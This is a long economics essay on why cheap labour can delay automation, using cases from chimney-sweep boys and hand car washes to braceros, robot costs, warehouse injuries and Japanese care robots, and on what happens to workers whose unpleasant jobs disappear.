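Marx explained such cases with his theory that the value of a thing depends on the labour needed to make it. Suppose it takes 60 days of labour to build a machine that saves 100 days of labour. A society that wanted to reduce toil would build it, since people would work 40 fewer days. But an employer doesn't pay for everything the workers produce. If the wages for 100 days equal the value of only 50 days' labour, the machine costs more than the workers, so the employer keeps them. Marx concluded that a communist society would have much more use for machinery. Few economists now accept his theory of value, but the point about wages doesn't depend on it, as the plant's figures show.

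Marx also gave examples of laws that changed the employer's calculation. He wrote that mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament banned women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in 1842. Ponies also took over some of the hauling. In the woollen industry, the law limited children under 13 to half a day's work, so mill owners had to organise them in two shifts. Factory inspectors reported in 1858 that many spinners had stopped employing these children and had added a piecing machine, a device for joining broken threads, with which one older worker could do the work of four or six children.

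### Climbing boys

British sweeps kept sending boys up chimneys for more than 70 years after a machine for the job was invented. The boys climbed flues that were often no wider than a large book, removing the soot with a brush and a metal scraper. Some got stuck and suffocated, and many who survived into adulthood developed a cancer of the scrotum caused by soot. Masters took boys from parents or parishes who could not afford to keep them, and usually gave them only food and a place to sleep.

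In 1803 a group of reformers in London founded a society to replace the boys and offered a prize for a machine. George Smart, a timber merchant and engineer, made one that year from hollow rods threaded on a cord, with a brush at the top. A man could push it up the flue from the hearth. It worked in most chimneys, but old houses often had flues with sharp bends, and the owner might have to pay a builder to put in small doors so that a sweep could reach them. Many householders also believed that a boy cleaned better and that a machine would scatter soot over the carpets.

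The machine was therefore not very expensive, but customers would have paid much of the cost of changing over. The people with the most crooked flues tended to own large old houses, and many of them sat in Parliament or served as magistrates. After an inquiry in 1817, the House of Commons supported a ban on climbing, but the House of Lords blocked it.

Parliament passed a series of weaker laws. An Act of 1788 had set a minimum age of eight for apprentices, and another in 1834 raised it to ten. In 1840 Parliament made it illegal for anyone under 21 to climb a flue, and in 1864 it increased the penalties. None of these Acts made any official responsible for enforcement. Volunteers had to find and prosecute cases, although the climbing took place inside private houses. The only witnesses were usually the sweep, the boy and a householder who had wanted the chimney cleaned that way. The magistrate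 might have the same kind of chimney at home. In the 1860s, according to Marx, parents were still selling more than 2,000 boys to sweeps, despite the law and the many machines available.

In February 1875 George Brewster, a boy of about eleven, died after his master sent him up a flue at a hospital near Cambridge. A court sentenced the master to six months' hard labour. Lord Shaftesbury, who had campaigned for decades against the use of boys as sweeps, used the case to get another Act passed that year. Every sweep now needed a certificate from the police, who had a duty to enforce the earlier laws. A sweep who used boys risked losing the right to trade, and the practice soon died out.

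The waste-sorting example helps to explain why the earlier bans had so little effect. Suppose the law forbids sorting by hand and fines the plant $1,000 per sorter for each day an inspector catches it. If that happens on one day in a hundred, the ban adds an average of $10 to the cost of each worker-day. The total is $105, still less than the machine's $110, so an owner who cares only about money will break the law. If inspectors catch the plant on one day in fifty, hand sorting costs $115 and the owner buys the machine. In theory, a higher fine has the same effect, but the 1864 Act shows that it achieves little when almost nobody checks. India has had similar trouble with its ban on cleaning sewers by hand.

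### Hand car washes

In Britain, cheap labour has also displaced machines that were already in use. Petrol stations used to wash cars with rollers or drive-through jets. The labour researchers Ian Clark and Trevor Colling found that there were virtually no hand car washes before 2004. The Petrol Retailers Association estimated that they had 70% of the market by 2018. *Far from Clean*, by Jardine, Trautrims and Gardner, reports both findings and puts the number of hand car washes at between 10,000 and 20,000. Nobody keeps an official count, and the association had an interest in making the competition look serious because its members own many of the machines. Still, hand car washes are a common sight in Britain.

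Many of the workers are Romanian or Albanian migrants. Police officers told Jardine and colleagues about workers who had no contract, received cash without a payslip and earned less than the minimum wage or nothing at all. Some didn't know there was a minimum wage, and others knew but were content with less. For many of them, as for the sorters, the job was better than anything else they could get.

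*Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* describes visits to 46 hand car washes in two cities between 2014 and 2017. At many of those on or beside open petrol stations, drivers queued for a hand wash while the machines stood unused. A petrol station that already owns a machine only has to cover its running costs on each wash, so the hand washers had to charge little or wash better to take its customers.

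The study counts 36 of the 46 sites as places where labour displaced technology, but this probably overstates the effect of cheap labour. Twenty of them were petrol stations that had already closed, largely because supermarkets had undercut their fuel prices, and their car-washing machines had shut down with them. At stations that stayed open, a small shop earned much more than a car wash. The ten hand car washes operating beside machines at open stations are better evidence, because customers there could choose between the two.

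Customers told the researchers that they also preferred a hand wash because they liked to watch the work and because people cleaned alloy wheels more thoroughly than a machine could. None of them mentioned working conditions. One leading supermarket chain has since banned independent hand washers from its car parks, introduced its own branded hand washing with a national company and begun to phase out its contracts for machines. So hand washing can probably compete with machines even when a large company runs it, though perhaps not so widely or so cheaply.

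Much of the advantage nonetheless depends on weak enforcement of the law. Britain had no licensing system for hand car washes, so anyone could open one. Jardine and colleagues note that France and Germany, which are comparable economies, have not had the same problem, and link this to how countries enforce environmental rules. A car wash that has to deal properly with its dirty water costs more to set up and is harder to run from a disused forecourt.

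Another advantage of casual workers over machines is that an employer can send them home when there is no work. *Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* cites a report that online retailers had built fully automated warehouses in Britain but barely used them, because agency workers were cheaper. The robots also failed far more often than the workers did. An employer unsure of next year's workload may not buy a machine unless it is much cheaper than labour.

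### The exclusion of Mexican farm workers in 1964

From 1942, an agreement between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican men, known as braceros, for seasonal work such as picking tomatoes and thinning sugar beet. The US government ended the programme in December 1964, shutting out almost half a million braceros, partly in the hope that farmers would have to pay Americans more.

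Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel tested whether that happened in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018). They compared farm wages in states that had depended heavily on braceros with wages in states that had employed few or none. Wages did not grow faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most workers, as they should have if the exclusion had raised pay. Farmers in those states also did not hire many more Americans.

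Farmers replaced the braceros with machines where they could. Engineers and plant breeders in California had already developed a tomato harvester and a tomato that ripened all at once and was tough enough for the machine to pick. Few growers used the harvester while braceros were available. Within about five years of the exclusion, machines were harvesting nearly all the state's tomatoes for canning and sauce. Farmers also mechanised more of the cotton and sugar beet harvests. Production of crops that no machine could pick well, such as asparagus and fresh strawberries, fell in the states that had relied on braceros.

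The waste-sorting example shows how employers can lose half their workers without raising anyone's pay. Suppose the town expels everyone who lives on informal earnings. The plant could attract people with ordinary jobs for $216 a day, but it buys the machine for $110 instead. It doesn't have to compete for workers, so nobody in the town gets a rise. Without the machine, the plant might pay the $216, or it might close and leave the town to bury its rubbish unsorted, much as growers gave up some of their asparagus.

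A shortage of workers can also encourage people to invent machines. Shmuel San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023) used a text search to match American patents to particular crops. After 1964, patents rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on braceros, especially for the tasks that took the most labour. This suggests that cheap labour had delayed the invention of machines as well as their purchase. Farmers had kept the braceros because they were better off with them, and farmland in the affected areas lost value because the new machines did not fully make up for the lost workers.

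Some farmers may have replaced the braceros with other Mexican workers. *A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy*, a study of Latino adolescents that reviews the history, notes that illegal immigration rose sharply after the programme ended because employers still wanted the labour. If many of these migrants went to the states that had lost braceros, they would have helped keep wages down there. But their arrival can't explain the sudden spread of the tomato harvester, since farmers with plenty of cheap pickers would have had less reason to buy one.

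A short interruption in the labor supply doesn't have the same effect. When Germany closed its borders to seasonal farm workers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials set up websites to connect farmers with people already in the country and offered financial incentives to take the jobs. According to *Seasonal workers wanted!*, few local people responded. The ban was brief, and asparagus farmers couldn't wait for someone to design a harvester. American growers in 1965 had reason to think the braceros were gone for good, and tomato growers already had a machine available.

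### What robots can do and what they cost

*What work can robots do?* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, is the most detailed recent attempt to apply the adoption rule to a whole economy. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. This includes automatic car washes and warehouse arms but excludes surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout, as InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026) explains. British drivers have been switching from automatic car washes, which count as robots under this definition, to hand car washes staffed by people.

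*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the research, describes how Anthropic's researchers examined about 19,000 tasks in some 900 American occupations, taking into account how much time each task takes and how many people do it. Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time. For each physical task, the researchers asked whether existing robots could do it and in what kind of place. Some robots work only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. Others can work in fairly orderly places such as warehouses, and a few can work in places as unpredictable as public roads.

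Robots can do about three-quarters of the physical work in at least one of these settings, which amounts to 34% of all working hours. They can do most of this work only in limited settings. For example, a robot that sorts parts in a purpose-built factory counts toward these figures even if it would be useless in an ordinary workshop. The researchers also compared costs and found that robots are cost-competitive with human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks.

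The difference arises partly because a job contains many tasks. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. 최 reports that using robots for those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is much more favourable to automation because robots can do 97% of it.

If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic expects robots to be competitive for 10% of tasks in about 40 years. An immediate 20% price cut would raise the share only from today's 0.3% to 0.8%. These figures use American wages, which are high by world standards. In countries where people earn a tenth as much, robots at the same price would presumably be competitive for even fewer tasks.

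The workers most exposed to robots are more likely than others to be men, have less education and earn less. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed, while nurses and general repair workers are not, because robots can do little of their work even in tightly controlled places. Exposure here depends on what robots can do and has little to do with how unpleasant a job is. For example, emptying a bedpan is harder for a robot than moving a box along a warehouse aisle, though more people would be glad to stop doing it.

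Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs exposed to robots than in others. Robots may not have caused all of this, since trade and the decline of unions affected many of the same jobs. Whatever the cause, lower wages in those jobs reduce what an employer would save by replacing more workers with robots.

Recent prices give some reason to doubt the 40-year estimate. A fall of 3% a year adds up to about 70% over 40 years. But the average cost of a humanoid robot fell to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in the first quarter of 2026, 33% less than in 2025, according to figures from the research firm GGII cited in a Chinese newspaper report, *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (扶, 2026). If all the costs of using robots fell by a third every year, they would fall by 70% in about three years.

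Other reports from China also describe falling robot prices. In August 2026, TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) quoted a Shenzhen manufacturer's claim that a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reported steep price cuts for commercial and industrial robots as production surged. But according to 扶, the leading manufacturer Unitree has cut its cost per humanoid by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200. That is faster than 3% a year, but much slower than a third.

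*Physical AI*, an investor's analysis (Palihapitiya, 2026), reports that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. At that rate, the line would take less than three days to match all the full-size humanoids sold worldwide in 2025. Travis Kalanick, who runs an industrial AI company called Atoms, thinks that humanoids suit small jobs in places built for people and that industry needs machines designed for one task. Such single-task machines seem suited to waste-sorting plants, where the same material passes along the same belt all day.

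A low purchase price doesn't by itself make a robot's work cheap. If a $14,000 humanoid lasted three years and worked 250 days a year, its purchase price would come to about $19 a day. If it worked half as fast as a person, matching a worker's daily output would take about $38, far below the $95 a day that the plant pays its sorters. But that figure leaves out repairs, supervision and the engineering needed to fit the robot to a particular job. The comparison also holds only if the robot can do the job. Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* quotes an executive of the Chinese manufacturer UBTech as saying that its Walker S2 humanoid reached only 30% to 50% of human productivity, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. Picking wet cardboard and broken glass out of household rubbish is a different kind of task, so those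 figures may not apply to it.

Rental prices better reflect the cost of a working day, because the owner must cover at least some of these other expenses. According to 扶, hiring a humanoid in China cost up to 10,000 yuan a day in 2025 and 800 to 1,500 yuan, or very roughly $115 to $215, in May 2026. A robot hired at $115 that did half a person's work would cost $230 per worker-day, more than even the $216 the plant would have to pay people with other options. If it could work a second shift, the cost would fall to $115, close to the $110 in the example but still more than the sorters' wage.

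So far, most new humanoid robots have not gone into unpleasant work. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. In such places a robot can attract customers as a novelty, so it doesn't have to be cheaper than a person.

Conventional industrial robots are much more common, and many are installed where wages are low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, although its factory workers earn far less than American ones. China's enormous manufacturing sector and many local robot makers probably make the machines cheaper to buy and install there. Low wages delay the purchase of a machine only if it still costs more than employing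 the worker.

If Chinese robot prices keep falling as they have since 2025, 40 years is probably much too long an estimate for warehouses and simple factory work. Such rapid change seems less likely in jobs that require dexterity in untidy places, which include much of the dirtiest work. In those jobs, the robot's capability and installation matter more than its price, and the workers are often among the cheapest to hire.

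### Why better-paid jobs go first

The adoption rule also affects which workers machines replace. Suppose a union at a second plant in the same town has won $130 a day for sorting waste. The workers there do the same job as those at the first plant and also have only $50 a day to fall back on. The $110 machine would save the second plant $20 per worker-day, but the first plant would lose $15 by using it. So the machine replaces the workers who earn $130, while those who earn $95 keep sorting by hand.

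In economics, a rent is the part of a wage above the least a worker would accept. The sorters at the second plant receive a rent of $40 a day, and those at the first only $5. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) that employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents, because a machine saves them the rent as well as the rest of the wage. Workers who lose such jobs also lose more income, since they can't easily find another job with as high a rent.

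Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016. In groups of similar workers that were heavily exposed to automation, the better-paid members lost the most and wages within the group became more equal. If automation had removed jobs at random within a group, it should have affected well-paid and badly paid members about equally. They attribute about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that effect to the loss of rents. These figures depend on their model, because nobody can directly observe what each worker could have earned elsewhere. But the pattern within groups is hard to explain if employers automated the worst-paid jobs first.

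This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that lower-paid workers are more exposed to robots, because a job can pay badly by national standards and still pay well compared with what the worker could get elsewhere. A warehouse packer on a union wage may earn less than the average American but far more than the next employer would offer. Exposure also depends only on what a robot can do, whereas an employer deciding whether to buy one has to consider the wage.

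The same reasoning suggests that employers have the least reason to automate jobs that people take only because they have nothing better. These jobs pay barely more than the least workers would accept given their fallback, so employers would save little or no rent by using a machine. Some machines will be cheap enough that employers adopt them anyway, as tomato growers might eventually have adopted the harvester even if the braceros had stayed. But if a machine's cost falls gradually, it will match the union plant's $130 first and must fall another $35 to match the sorters' $95.

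## What automation does to danger and drudgery where it is adopted

When a machine takes over only some of the tasks in a job, the employer reorganises the remaining tasks around it. Whether the people who stay have a better job depends on which tasks the machine does and how the employer uses the time it saves.

In a hypothetical warehouse, a worker who collects customers' orders spends 40 minutes of each hour pulling a heavy cart along the aisles and 20 minutes taking 60 items off the shelves. The company buys robots that bring the shelves to her. If it still expects 60 items an hour, she can rest for 40 minutes. If it expects 180, she spends the whole hour reaching and bending, and makes three times as many of these movements as before. The robots eliminate the cart-pulling in both cases, but a company that has paid for them will usually want more than 60 items an hour.

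### Factory robots and injuries

Industrial robots do jobs such as welding, painting and packing. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) examines how they affected injuries in the United States, using the federal safety agency's records from about 80,000 employers a year between 2005 and 2011. Nobody counts the robots in each local area, so the researchers estimated the number from the area's industries. A place with many car workers, for example, was assigned a large share of the national increase in car-factory robots. Local conditions might affect both robot use and injuries, so they also predicted the spread of American robots from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe.

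One study found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 7.1. The drop came from manufacturing, where almost all the robots were. Injuries had not already been falling faster in the late 1990s in the areas that gained more robots after 2005, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the drop.

Injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer to another job fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but the worst of these, those that led to time off, showed no significant change. Gihleb and colleagues cite a warning that employers may not report days off reliably, so robots could have had an effect that does not appear in the records.

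An injury rate can also fall without anyone's job becoming safer. Suppose a factory has 100 workers. Ten are welders, who suffer two injuries a year, and the other 90 suffer five. The rate is seven per 100 workers. If robots replace all ten welders, it falls to about 5.6, although the remaining workers face the same risks as before. The American figures can't show how much of the improvement came about this way.

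German survey data are more useful here because they follow the same people over time. Gihleb and colleagues tracked 6,228 workers between 1994 and 2016 and measured the growth of robots in the industry where each had worked in 1994. A typical increase in robots (one standard deviation) made these workers 4% less likely to be in a very physically demanding occupation and 5% less likely to report a disability. About 6% of the sample had a disability, so the second effect is small, roughly three fewer people in every 1,000, but the people who benefited were already working in these industries in 1994.

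The effects on mental health differed between the two countries. In the United States, the same increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by about 10% and led people to report roughly half a day more of poor mental health each month. It had no clear effect on suicide. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost their jobs and people who had never worked near a robot, so they don't show that working with robots is bad for mental health. The researchers suspect the harm came from fear and pressure in the local job market.

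In Germany they found no significant effect on workers' psychological burden or satisfaction with work and life. They point out that robots did not cause disruptive job losses there, and that manufacturing workers who retrained were even less likely to become unemployed. The contrast supports their explanation, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that industrial robots had improved workplace safety in Chinese cities, according to VoxDev, a site where economists summarise their research.

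Robots can bring new dangers, especially when they move among people. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes how a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State, even though such vehicles have sensors to detect people in their path. Machines are safest when they keep people away from the danger altogether, as when a robot deals with a chemical spill.

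### Fewer falls and more strains in warehouses

Amazon uses robots in many of its warehouses, but not all. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Their data came from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

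George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains how the researchers separated severe from non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work. After non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, people often move to lighter duties but keep working. "Non-severe" may be misleading for some of these, since a damaged shoulder can hurt for years without leading to a day off.

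With these percentages, total injuries rise unless severe injuries made up about two-thirds of them to begin with. This may help explain an earlier finding by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation. Its journalists obtained internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found that injury rates were 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The comparison couldn't show that robots caused the difference.

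Amazon disputed how the journalists had classified serious injuries, and said that the time it gave people to recover had inflated the numbers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the classification is a real problem, because whether a sprain counts as severe depends partly on whether the employer sends the worker home or gives her lighter work. If warehouses with robots have more light work to offer, some injuries there could be classified as less severe without being any less painful.

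The results for warehouses are nearly the reverse of those for American factories, where injuries fell overall but those that led to time off did not. This is probably because the robots do different tasks. A packing robot in a factory takes over the repeated movement that wears out a person's wrists and back, while a warehouse robot takes over the walking and hauling and leaves the repeated movement to the picker.

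Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. According to George Mason University, the increase was especially sharp during Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when the warehouses are busiest. There would be less reason to expect such peaks if the equipment were harmful regardless of speed.

The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and said it was better than working in an older warehouse. But some had to pick two or three times as many items as workers elsewhere, and they described burning out or "zoning out" from the repetition. Both accounts can be true, because a job can become easier on the legs while tiring the shoulders and mind more.

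### Control over the work

A job can get worse for reasons other than speed. In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses belonging to an American retailer he calls Sigma. Some used robots, some used conveyor belts, and in others workers pulled carts that could weigh hundreds of pounds. Sigma's productivity targets and actual output did not differ significantly between the three types of warehouse, so a faster pace can't explain the differences he found.

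Workers in the warehouses with robots reported about the same physical demands as those in the warehouses with carts. The robots did the hauling, but people still picked up the items. The workers with robots also had less control over their tasks, used fewer skills, and got less support from supervisors and colleagues. They felt more alienated and worried more about losing their jobs, although managers said they had laid nobody off after bringing in robots, and personnel records showed no such layoffs. Conditions were much the same in the warehouses with conveyor belts, so these problems aren't unique to robots.

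Workers who pulled carts reported greater physical and mental demands than others in the same warehouses, but they were also more satisfied with their jobs. They could choose their own route and speed, and they found ways to chat along the way even though managers discouraged it. An engineer trying to eliminate drudgery might well automate the cart first, which would also remove some of what workers liked about the job.

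The choice of robot matters too. Some of Sigma's robots travel through the warehouse with a worker, while others bring shelves to a worker at a small workstation. People at the workstations reported higher physical demands, less use of their skills and less support than those who moved around with a robot. Kowalski did not observe the same warehouses before and after automation, so other differences between the warehouses may have contributed. But the workers compared do the same work for the same company, which removes many of the usual differences.

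Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, looked for similar effects in 20 European countries. They combined worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with figures for robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries. Doubling the number of robots reduced workers' sense that their work was meaningful by 0.9% and their autonomy, or freedom to decide how to do it, by 1%.

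These effects are small, but the researchers argue that they add up because some industries have far more robots than others. They estimate that if food manufacturers had as many robots for their size as car makers, a 7.5-fold increase, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. Those figures are about 7.5 times the effect of a single doubling. If each doubling had the same effect, a 7.5-fold increase would reduce both by only about 3%, so the larger estimates need some caution. The study also measures robots in a person's industry, and many of the people it covers may never have worked with one.

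Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. People who worked with computers, which the researchers interpret as being in control of the machine, lost none. The loss of meaning was about the same whatever tasks people did. Giving workers control of the machine may therefore restore some of their autonomy without making the work feel more meaningful.

Artificial intelligence can affect a job even where there are no robots. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, compared Germans in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. They found no sizeable harm to wellbeing or mental health. Health improved slightly if it changed at all, possibly because jobs had become less physically demanding. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being* (2023), explains that they measured exposure by each person's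 first occupation so that later job changes caused by AI would not distort the comparison. The data end before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about working with the systems of 2026.

### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care workers in Japan have hard, badly paid jobs. In 2017 they earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902, and about one in seven of those who left the work gave back pain as a reason. Care work had about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the Japanese economy as a whole. The government has subsidised robots in the hope of easing the shortage, so employers have had a reason to buy machines that would make workers more likely to stay.

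*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. The most common were monitors that detect when a resident has got out of bed or fallen, followed by devices that help staff lift people. A home that is short of staff may be more likely to buy a robot, which would make robots appear to reduce employment. To account for this, the researchers used differences in subsidies between prefectures, some of which planned to pay for many robots and others for none.

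On this method, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Managers with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. The entire increase came from staff on part-time, temporary or other flexible contracts, who usually receive fewer benefits. The number of regular staff may have fallen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

The 28% increase is surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so it would mean about 12 more people in a home that may have bought little more than some bed sensors. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots found only 3% to 8% more staff. The survey also counted each home's workers but not their hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time carers would appear to have more staff even though residents received no more care.

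*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), a later study of Japanese homes, found that as robots took over particular tasks, care workers put more of their effort into work that depended on human contact. Homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. These are good signs, since a rushed carer may neglect to turn someone in bed. But homes with robots that help residents move about also had more falls, which make more work for staff.

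James Wright spent seven months doing fieldwork in one Japanese care home that was trying out a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid robot called Pepper. He found that the robots gave carers more tasks, made parts of their work less skilled and raised the home's costs. He also found substantial evidence, from interviews at several other homes, that staff and residents had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

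Both accounts can be right. Homes with robots may employ more staff because people have to set up, move and supervise the robots. Eggleston and colleagues themselves cite research showing that care robots create maintenance work and that staff have to help residents deal with them. We can't tell from the number of employees whether each one's work is easier.

The studies also covered different machines. The link between robots and extra staff was strongest for monitors, which can save a carer from walking over to check on a sleeping resident. A robotic seal needs a resident to hold it and usually a carer to bring it. Vogt and Koenig, who visited Japanese care homes in 2019, observed that information technology, such as that used for keeping records, saved carers more time than robotic devices did, and that it eased their mental stress but not their physical hardship.

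The survey counted homes that had adopted robots, whether or not staff used them every day. A home that kept its lifting machine in a cupboard might still have been counted. If there were many such homes, the survey would understate what robots can do when staff use them, and Wright's interviews would explain why so many staff don't use them.

The two accounts agree most closely about job security. Wright warned that robots could make care work more precarious, and the growth in flexible contracts fits that warning. He also warned that robots could make it easier to bring in migrant carers, because machines can help overcome barriers of language and culture. Eggleston and colleagues found that homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants, but saw no sign that the robots were the cause.

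### Who decides how people work with the machine

At Sigma, senior managers chose where to put robots without asking the workers and, at first, with little involvement from warehouse managers. Kowalski expects other companies to do much the same, since managers mostly buy robots to raise productivity and cut labour costs, and no general US rule requires them to involve workers. His research team had set up joint problem-solving committees at eight randomly chosen warehouses, but the committees did not deal with technology, and he does not report whether they improved anything.

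The usual advice is to involve workers before buying the machine. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* quotes Thomas Kochan, who studies industrial relations at MIT, as saying that companies should design the technology and the work together. This is sensible because some decisions are hard to reverse. Once a company has built its warehouse around fixed workstations, a committee can still ask for slower targets or job rotation, but it can't easily give pickers back the freedom to walk around.

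Workers can also influence an employer if they are able to leave. Japanese nursing homes that were trying to raise wages to keep their staff were more likely to have robots, and a manager who can't find another carer has good reason to care whether a machine protects the current carer's back. Warehouse workers with robots also thought more about leaving than those with carts. But a new picker at Sigma could start working with a robot after about an hour's instruction, compared with several weeks for the older methods, so the company can much more quickly replace anyone who leaves. A picker who needs the job to pay the rent has to keep up when the target triples, unless they have another decent job to go to.

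## What happens to people whose unpleasant jobs disappear

People who take an unpleasant job out of need have usually chosen the best option open to them. If a machine takes over the job and nothing better replaces it, they have to settle for something they had already turned down as worse. Economists use the same reasoning to defend sweatshops against boycotts, and it applies whether a boycott, a ban or a machine eliminates the job.

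The sorters at the waste-sorting plant could each earn $50 a day on the street but chose to sort rubbish for $95. They know what both jobs are like and prefer sorting at these rates of pay, though a visitor may find it revolting. Anyone who wants to end this work for the sorters' sake has to explain what they will live on instead.

The objection is weaker in some circumstances. A worker who doesn't know how dangerous her job is could be better off losing it, even though she would never have quit. Sometimes another person chose the job for the worker, as when parents sold boys to chimney sweeps. The objection also assumes that the worker's other options stay the same. When many jobs disappear from one place at once, other work there may pay less, or new and better work may appear.

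### The plant dismisses its sorters

Suppose the sorting machines become cheap enough to do one worker's daily work for $80. The plant can't match that by cutting pay, because the sorters will leave if they earn less than $90 a day. It buys the machines and dismisses all 100 people.

How the sorters fare depends on the rest of the town's economy. Suppose first that no new jobs appear. Another 400 people already live on informal earnings of $50 a day each, or $20,000 in total. If customers won't spend more just because there are more street stalls, the 100 sorters will have to share that $20,000 with them, leaving each person with $40 a day. The least the sorters would accept for another unpleasant job then falls from $90 a day to $72, which is 1.8 times $40.

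Suppose instead that 100 ordinary jobs at $120 a day open at the same time, and the sorters get them. An employer who wanted to hire the sorters for another unpleasant job would have to offer $216 a day.

In both cases, nobody sorts waste by hand, so 100 fewer people have bad jobs. But the sorters face less pressure to accept the next bad job only if they get the new jobs. If they don't, employers can hire them for it for less than before.

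The new jobs might also go to other people. If employers prefer 100 of the street sellers, perhaps because they have more schooling, the sorters take their places on the street. The street still has 400 sellers sharing $20,000, so each earns $50. The town has 100 fewer people in poverty, but none of those 100 used to work at the plant.

| | Sorters' daily income | Street sellers' daily income | Least the sorters would accept for unpleasant work |
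|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $95 | $50 | $90 |
| No new jobs | $40 | $40 | $72 |
| Sorters get 100 new jobs | $120 | $50 | $216 |
| Street sellers get 100 new jobs | $50 | $50 for those still selling | $90 |

If no new jobs appear, most of the harm falls on street sellers who never worked at the plant. A sorter's cash income drops by $55 a day, but she no longer has to put up with the dirt. She wants 1.8 times what she could earn elsewhere to sort waste, so $95 for sorting was worth about as much to her as $52.78 from street selling, and her real loss is equivalent to about $13 a day. Each street seller loses $10 a day, but there are four times as many street sellers as sorters. In total, the street sellers lose $4,000 a day and the sorters lose the equivalent of about $1,280, so a researcher who followed only the dismissed workers would miss three-quarters of the harm.

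Treating the $20,000 as fixed is a simplification. More stalls might attract a little more business, but the sorters used to spend some of their $9,500 a day in the town, so the total could also fall. At $72, people would again be cheaper than the machines, but the plant has already bought the machines, so rehiring people would save only the running costs. The outcome would also be different if the plant compensated people from its savings.

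### Why a ban on child labour can raise wages

Removing an option can help poor people if it makes their labour scarce. In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) showed how a ban on employing children could do this. In their model, parents send a child to work only when the family would otherwise be too poor, and adults can do the children's work.

In an invented example of the model, a town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does half as much work as an adult. Parents keep a child at home if the adult earns at least $60 a day. If everyone works, employers have the equivalent of 150 adults and pay each adult $40 a day and each child $20. If only the adults work, labour is scarcer and employers pay them $65.

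The town can remain at either wage indefinitely. When adults earn $40, every family needs its child's wage, so the children work, and their work keeps adult pay at $40. Adult pay of $65 also sustains itself, because families can then do without the child's wage and keep their children at home. One family can't move the town from the low wage to the high one, because it would lose $20 by withdrawing its child and barely affect anyone's pay. This is nearly the reverse of Cohen's locked room, where any one person could leave but not all ten.

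A ban withdraws all the children from work at once, and the resulting shortage of labour raises adult wages. Family income rises from $60 to $65 a day, and parents would then keep their children at home even if the government repealed the law. But this depends on how much more employers will pay adults. If the adult wage rose only to $45, the ban would cost each family $15 a day, and the objection about removed options would apply in full. Basu and Van say that the popular case for a ban is much weaker if parents send children to work so the family can survive.

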